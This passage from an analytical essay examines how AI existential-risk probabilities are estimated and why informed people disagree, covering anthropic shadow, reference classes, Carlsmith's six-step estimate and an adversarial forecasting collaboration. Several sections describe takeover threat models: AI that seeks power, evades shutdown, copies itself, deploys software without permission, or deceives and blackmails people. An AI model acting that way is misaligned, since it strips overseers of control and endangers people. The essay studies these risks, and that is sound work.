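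Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in a million years, when humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption leaves 550 with people, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This gap widens as the disaster becomes more lethal, and if nobody could survive the disaster, its absence from the past is no evidence that the risk is low. They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, where scientists rely heavily on traces found on Earth.

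Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The 9% is what survivors should expect to find in the rocks if they already know that the true chance is 50%, whereas geologists know what is in the rocks and want to estimate the chance.

Suppose there are also 1,000 quieter planets, where an eruption has a 10% chance. Eruptions strike 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those 100. A survivor finds traces of an eruption but doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on. She could be on any of 50 dangerous planets or 10 quiet ones, so the odds are five to one that hers is dangerous. The odds were the same before anyone died, when eruptions had struck 500 dangerous planets and 100 quiet ones. Everyone died on nine-tenths of the planets struck in each group, so the deaths didn't change the odds, and she can use the geological record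 without adjusting for them.

Thomas makes the same point with an imaginary observer on Mars who studies Earth's volcanoes but was never in danger from them. Unlike people on Earth, she could have seen humanity die out. But both now know the same facts about Earth's past, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate of the risk. On this view, long survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin rarely lands heads.

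The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion. A commenter objected that people can only observe worlds in which they survived, so the calculation should take survival for granted. The post tests this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If surviving gave her no evidence about which gun she had, she should be equally willing to use either gun for a second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance.

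The post describes one set of assumptions under which the anthropic shadow argument works. The first is that a great many inhabited planets face the same unknown risk. Some observers will then exist even if the risk is high, so their existence is no evidence that it is low. The second is that people reason as though they were picked at random from all observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for beings on other planets, and other ways of choosing the group remove the effect. The anthropic shadow is therefore a weak basis for correcting risk estimates.

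Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their upper limits on the yearly extinction risk against this worry. Perhaps people could study their past only after a long period of development, in which case they would find a long history whatever the risk. But if the risk had been very high, most survivors would have developed early and would find a short history. If a single chance event separates early humans from people who can study their past, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if early development was practically impossible. Thomas considers even this correction unnecessary, because a long period of development is itself evidence that the yearly risk was low.

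Turchin (2022), however, accepts the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that some natural catastrophe is long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

A more ordinary kind of survivorship bias matters more for AI. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This reveals almost nothing about the diet, because anyone who had died of one could not have been in the sample. The list of 24 technologies has a similar flaw. Its compilers looked for technologies that had spread widely and proved useful, so one that ruined the first society to adopt it would probably not appear. Nuclear weapons don't appear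 either. The same selection exaggerates the benefits. Because all 24 technologies were useful, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 25/26 chance, or 96%, of being useful too, but the selection criteria had already excluded useless technologies.

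## Why do base rates not settle the question?

A forecaster who treats advanced AI as another general-purpose technology can start from a 3.8% risk of extinction. One who treats it as a more capable rival, as *Homo sapiens* was to the Neanderthals, can start from an 83% chance of displacement. Both calculations are correct, but the forecasters disagree about which past cases AI resembles, and counting more cases won't resolve that disagreement.

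Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek says it arises when people can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Choosing the narrowest class that still has plenty of data doesn't always solve it. Suppose an insurer has a 50-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons. In its records, 8% of smokers his age died within ten years, compared with 2% of marathon runners. Neither class is narrower than the other, and the class of smokers who run marathons contains only three people, all still alive, which is too few to give a reliable rate. The narrowest class for machines that outdo people at everything has no data at all, because no such machine has existed.

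Hájek argues that the reference class problem applies to p(doom) even when it is a degree of belief and not a frequency. Any theory that distinguishes reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones has to say which facts about the past should constrain our beliefs. A theory that allows any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but can't explain why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* likewise concludes that calling a probability a credence leaves the main difficulty unresolved.

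Insurers can use base rates despite the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many cases at once but can't solve it for any single case. They therefore can't solve it for advanced AI, because humanity's first encounter with machines more capable than itself is a single case.

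### Similar cases or mechanisms

Taking the outside view means predicting from similar past cases, while taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case and how it works. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people rely too heavily on the inside view and so make overoptimistic plans. Its best-known example, retold in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a team that Kahneman joined to write a school curriculum. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had ignored this when making his own guess. The team finished eight years later.

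Experiments support the same conclusion. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes one where people's "realistic" forecasts were indistinguishable from their best-case forecasts. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to forecast from a reference class of comparable projects, especially for non-routine work.

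All this evidence concerns projects with many finished predecessors. It shows that people neglect good data on past cases, but not that poor data predicts outcomes better than a good understanding of the mechanism.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how far the outside view applies to AI. Hanson's reference class was the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. He expected AI to bring another enormous jump, but he doubted that a single project would overtake everyone else, because the gains from earlier jumps had come from many contributors. Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry had left the human brain unchanged, whereas an AI system might redesign itself and quickly pull far ahead. Hanson thought such untested theories deserved less trust than the historical record. Yudkowsky, who recommends the outside view for personal planning, thought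 it worked only when the same kind of process produces the old cases and the new one.

The exchange didn't settle the matter, and probably couldn't have, because choosing a reference class is itself an inside-view judgement. Hanson needed some theory of what drives growth to decide that farming and industry were the right comparisons, so the outside view can't entirely replace the inside view.

### The case against using any number

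The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities altogether, though they don't object to forecasting by academics or companies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain any particular p(doom) to a sceptic. They consider three ways someone might try to justify such an estimate.

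Induction predicts from past cases, and its accuracy depends on how similar those cases are to the one being predicted. In car insurance, the choice of past cases might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to predict this way. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have based an estimate on failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than either example. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

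Deduction needs a trustworthy model. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI uses a comparison with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. It rests on much weaker assumptions and does not show whether people could control the system.

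Without comparable past cases or a good model, forecasters must rely on subjective estimates. People might still trust these if the forecaster had a good track record, but success at predicting elections is no reason to believe a forecast that aliens will land next year. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records barely show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Both are graded by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, exaggerating worsens the second forecaster's score by about a third of a millionth of a point per question, while luck typically moves a score by about 0.3. They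 calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

That figure overstates the difficulty. It is based on the two forecasters answering different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred can reveal the difference between them. If both instead answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 800 questions would be enough, because the second forecaster would expect eight of the events to happen and only about four would. Researchers could run such a test on floods or bank failures. The reference class problem would remain, because a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods may be no good at predicting AI.

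The essay also gives reasons to suspect that estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks companies must first show that their products are safe would put the burden on the companies instead.

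### What the replies achieve

One reply, which AI Impacts also gives in defence of its survey, is that nobody can really avoid relying on a numerical estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith observes that people's actions are often bets about the future, even when they make no forecast. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion but refuses to spend $10 billion on a measure that would halve the risk. On cost grounds, the refusal makes sense only if the risk is below 0.02%, the level at which halving it would be worth $10 billion.

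The example shows that a decision can imply a limit on the probability, but not an exact figure. The government might also have refused because it doubted that the measure would work. A researcher in risk analysis, commenting on an essay by Marcus, suggested finding the probability at which a particular decision would change, then asking whether the risk is above or below it.

The first reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a commenter asked how they could know this if the probabilities are so unreliable. Their claim compares two probabilities, even though it needs no exact figure. Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. Asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what happens if nobody intervenes, but AI risk does not, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in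 order to sell them. It is therefore unclear which safety work a p(doom) should leave out.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, since others can track who is right about AI progress. This works for milestones such as test scores or job losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but it doesn't help much with extinction.

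Even without a base rate, some probability estimates are less reasonable than others, and a vague estimate can still rule out extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor would dismiss an unexplained 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, even though alien landings have no useful reference class either.

Allowing for error also makes extreme estimates more moderate. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and that the risk would then be 5%. Her overall estimate must be at least 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 500 times what her argument implies. A pessimist whose argument implies 99.9% might allow a 10% chance that it is mistaken, in which case he would put the risk at 20%. His overall estimate falls to about 92%. This reasoning rules out near certainty in either direction for anyone who doubts their own argument a little,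 but it excludes few of the estimates in the public debate, almost all of which lie between 0.05% and 92%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters without a good base rate often break the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

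| Step | What has to happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Serious damage | Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
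| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 5.1% |

The incentives step could fail if simpler, specialised systems can do most jobs well enough. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because a system with imperfect goals only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems. He also gave disempowerment 40%, because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into acting.

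He called these numbers unstable. Entering low and high values for every step gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Faster AI progress alone would hardly explain the increase, because the other five steps would give only 7.9% even if feasibility were certain. He had probably become more worried about at least one of those steps too.

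The report's twelve reviewers gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), and seven were below Carlsmith's 5%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters answered the same questions. The table compares their combined answers with Carlsmith's original figures and those of two reviewers, the researcher Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

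| Step | Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Serious damage | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 44% |
| Stated overall estimate | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

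Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differ by at most a factor of five on each step, but these differences compound when the steps are multiplied, so their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their main disagreement with Carlsmith was about what would happen once powerful, badly aligned systems existed, which they were much more hopeful about.

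### Is the product too low?

Yudkowsky has argued that long chains of steps mislead people into giving low probabilities. If someone is reluctant to go above 80% on any uncertain claim, six steps at 80% each give 26%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the same basic argument into four steps, which at 80% each would give 41%.

Carlsmith checked for this by shortening his own argument to three steps. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because he already knew the longer version's answer. In the table, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters also gave overall estimates higher than the product of their estimates for each step. Some of the superforecasters' gap may come from combining many people's answers one step at a time. Still, the gaps suggest that chains of steps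 lower the result, sometimes by a lot.

But asking directly for the overall probability isn't neutral either, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. The estimate also depends on whether a forecaster breaks catastrophe or survival into steps. Soares objected that many things have to go right for us to survive. If a good future depends on six achievements, each 80% likely given the ones before it, its probability is only 26%. A forecaster could estimate both outcomes step by step, and would have to revise something if the two probabilities didn't add up to 100%.

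Another objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, alignment difficulty and serious damage each have an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 20%. But the chance of both is half of 80% × 80% plus half of 10% × 10%, or 32.5%. If alignment does prove difficult, the chance of serious damage therefore rises from 45% to 72%.

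Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He says he raised his figure for serious damage a good deal for that reason. The multiplication is therefore sound, but people find it hard to imagine fully the world after four pieces of bad news. If they don't raise the later probabilities enough, their product will be too low.

Carlsmith's estimate omits other routes to disaster, which is easier to confirm. He calls it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since systems could seek power without every step happening as he describes. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for this. He also leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power, and harmful systems that don't seek power. His 5% is therefore not his full p(doom), although people often quote it as if it were. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30% to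 Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% to any existential catastrophe from AI.

### Uncertainty about each step

The objections about long chains, correlated steps and omitted routes all suggest that a product like Carlsmith's is too low. But Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry posted under the name Froolow, argues that multiplying best guesses makes the risk look higher than it probably is. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and both values seem equally likely. The best guess for each step is 50%, so the product is 25%. But the true risk is equally likely to be 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. In three of these four cases it is far below 25%, because a single low step makes the whole chain unlikely.

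Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using steps similar to Carlsmith's. He asked them to assume that AGI is invented, and he set no deadline. Their average direct estimate of catastrophe was 23.2%, and multiplying their average answers for the steps again gave a lower figure, 18.7%. He then simulated many forecasts by combining different people's answers to the steps. About a third of the results were below 1%, and only 7.6% were above 35%. His headline figure was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

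The 1.6% depends on how Bates averaged his results. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so very low results pull it down sharply. A reader commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk* calculated an ordinary mean of 9.65% and argued that this was the right number for a bet. Suppose a gamble wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, which makes the gamble worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so someone using it would turn down a good bet. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred his average, and that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

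The spread also has problems, because mixing different people's answers removes the correlations between each person's answers. The reviews of Carlsmith suggest that a person who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. In the two-step example, if the steps were equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the risk would be either 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%.

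The phrase "live in a low-risk world" is also unclear. The same commenter pointed out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can be described as an even chance of facing a 1% or a 19% risk, or as a 90% chance of facing a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of facing a 99.1% risk. Under the second description, people have a 90% chance of living in a low-risk world, but their overall chance of drawing the dangerous ball is still 10%. Uncertainty about the steps is therefore no reason to bet on a lower risk.

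The spread does show how much research could change people's minds. In the two-step example with independent steps, learning that one step is 10% likely cuts the overall risk from 25% to 5%, and learning that it is 90% likely raises the overall risk to 45%. Bates therefore recommends spending less effort on predicting when AGI will arrive and more on finding out whether alignment is easy. His respondents' average answer on alignment difficulty was 72.8%, but Carlsmith's reviewers gave answers from 0.1% to 95%.

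## Why do informed people still disagree?

Carlsmith's reviewers read the same argument and came to very different conclusions. People like them may misunderstand one another, expect different events over the next few years, or disagree about something deeper. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds.

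### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had said in the XPT that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the people in this group. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

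The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also met an opponent on a video call and tried to summarise the opponent's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts in three group sessions.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the concerned group had lowered their forecasts and none had raised them. Three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, so the sceptics' arguments had little to do with even this small change.

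The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled billions of people wouldn't count.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described its opponents' best arguments much as the opponents themselves did. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed one exception. The sceptics left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

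Small shifts in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said such a project had changed their beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Which events would change their minds

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions about whether an event would happen by 2030, whose answers might change someone's forecast for 2100. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated how much learning the answer would narrow or widen the gap for the median pair of opponents.

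| Event by 2030 (2070 for economic growth) | Concerned group's median probability | Sceptics' median probability | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world | 25% | 1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complicated model car | 20% | 5% | Narrows by 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | Narrows by 2.1% |
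| AI writes better AI software and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | Narrows by 1.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | Narrows by 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | Almost none |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 43% | 2% | Widens by 5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | Widens by 10.3% |

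Even the best of these questions would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. The institute called the median pair for that question Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't, while Blake would hardly change his estimate either way. The gap would therefore grow to about 30.3 points or shrink to about 19.2. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which the institute combined into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about one point less than before.

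By Yael's own forecast, the gap wouldn't narrow on average. With a 31.5% chance of the finding, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as at the start. This holds for anyone with consistent beliefs, because a person who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried. The institute's figure falls only because the institute gives some weight to Blake's lower forecast.

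Consistency limits the sceptics even more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

Distrust between the groups also limited how much the cruxes could change their forecasts. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people who already reasoned like them would change their minds.

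These conditional forecasts are shaky. In one question, participants considered a scenario with two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After thinking for about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. The institute also didn't ask what people would believe after several surprises at once, though a combination might close far more of the gap than any single surprise.

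### How much is about timing

Both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

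The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because physical skills might develop more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The institute then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

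| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group therefore gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. (The separate medians needn't add up exactly.) Timing explains only part of this near-agreement. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder outcomes by the same date cut that ratio to less than five. In percentage points, however, including them widened the gap from 20 to 27, and it shrank to 10 only over the longer period. The sceptics expect AI to do serious harm more slowly and to stop short of wiping people out.

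### Two views of the future

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* traces the dispute to broader beliefs about the world. Sceptics tend to see change as gradual and society as resilient, while concerned experts expect more sudden change. The two groups also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate. Two works from 2025 develop these outlooks into full arguments.

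In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to choose what a modern AI system will want. By "want" they mean reliably steer towards some outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they can't read its aims from those numbers. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced people who also enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Training that rewards helpfulness could likewise produce aims that coincide with helpfulness during training but diverge from it later.

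If such a system became far more capable than people, it could kill everyone without hating anyone. Almost any aim would be easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and without humans who might switch the system off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a top program can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a system like this might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of such systems worldwide.

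*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about 40 years. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

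Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence alone would give AI control. They argue that people today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but tools and institutions have made them far more powerful, and AI adds to those tools. In their view, AI doesn't need perfect aims to be safe, because companies can restrict what it has access to, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down. A system that followed instructions literally, without regard for the consequences, would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and would rather make society resilient than halt development.

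### Where the two views part

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change is strongest for hospitals, factories and schools. It is weaker for AI research itself, because an AI company could use a new system to help design the next one without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this possibility for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would build better successors, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

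They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and many of them thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power. The interviews are a year old, so they are better evidence of each side's reasons than of what these people think now.

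Faster progress wouldn't necessarily bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues found that if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, ten participants would become more worried about an existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their minds. Some would see such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others would see it as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived.

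The two sides also disagree about what capable systems would aim for. Sceptics in the collaboration argued that only a tiny share of possible goals involve killing people, and that systems trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. Blake pointed out that no society has tried to kill every cockroach. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. On this view, a system could destroy humanity as a side effect, much as a builder destroys an anthill.

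Sceptics count the possible AI goals that require human extinction, which are rare, while the concerned group counts those that would leave room for humans, which may also be rare. Neither count gives a probability of catastrophe, because developers don't pick goals at random. The risk depends on whether the behaviour that training rewards carries over to situations unlike the training, especially when a system has much more power than before.

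Even if some AI systems acquire harmful aims, people might notice and correct the problem in time. The sceptics expected early harm to provoke a strong response, and political reactions in 2023 persuaded some of the concerned group that this was more likely than they had thought. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that success in correcting weak systems may not carry over to a system that can outwit its makers. Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, which would leave outsiders knowing less about the systems they most need to understand.

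The remaining disagreement is about how much a system could do with intelligence alone. Sceptics argued that it would need advanced robots and that killing everyone is extremely hard. The concerned group answered that it could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them. The difficulty of finding the last survivors can't explain the whole gap, because when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. One concerned participant offered a better argument for the sceptics' position, which is that many AI systems with similar ability but different interests might stop any one of them from taking over.

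A disagreement about evidence underlies all this. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside machines much smarter than themselves. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for using them. That is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI kills everyone, and an equally good reason to distrust detailed stories about how institutions keep AI under control.

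### Does knowledge make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts to test whether sceptics simply know less about AI safety, which would make the dispute easier to settle. He found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the field's main concepts, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), his respondents fell into two camps, one that viewed AI as a controllable tool and gave a low p(doom), and another that viewed it as an uncontrollable agent and gave a high one.

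Field's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and people who think of AI as a tool may see no point in learning terms that describe it as an agent. His survey also measured familiarity with only one side's ideas. A test of the other side's evidence, such as how slowly factories adopted electric motors, might well show that the most worried experts knew the least.

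The adversarial collaboration is a better test because its sceptics read the case for concern and discussed it for weeks. Their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain why some researchers have never considered the danger, but it can't explain why people who have studied the arguments still reject them. However, most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and machine-learning researchers might respond differently to the same reading.

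### Careers and communities

Each side also has social explanations for the other's beliefs. Some interviewees in Field and colleagues' study said that people who strongly believe in transformative AI tend to leave universities for the leading companies. There, they regularly discuss self-improving AI, with encouragement from their leaders. More sceptical interviewees added that these companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

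Academics face pressure in the other direction. One professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that researchers who don't criticise seem uninformed. Another interviewee said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being dismissed as crackpots, and a company researcher said academics fear losing funding. Company researchers also claimed the advantage of having watched the systems improve at close range and having seen earlier objections fail.

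Field and colleagues recruited their sample partly through these networks. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. The team asked for people who disagreed, which helps, but a sample recruited this way can't show how widespread the divide is.

Safety researchers outside the companies have their own motives for believing in the danger. A commenter on the institute's announcement wrote that if these researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and thought superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds. That seems true of money and sense of purpose, but superforecasters built their reputations on a method that favours past frequencies and gradual change. They too would lose something by admitting that the method fails on a question this important.

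None of these motives shows who is right. Exaggerating AI's power may help a company raise money, but the company also has reason to play down the chance that its product will kill its customers. A researcher who would lose funding by discussing an intelligence explosion may also have excellent technical reasons to doubt it. The social explanations are more useful for deciding how much weight to give agreement. If ten colleagues at an AI company or on a forecasting team discuss AI every day and give the same estimate, they provide much less evidence than ten strangers who reached it separately.

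### The incidents of 2026

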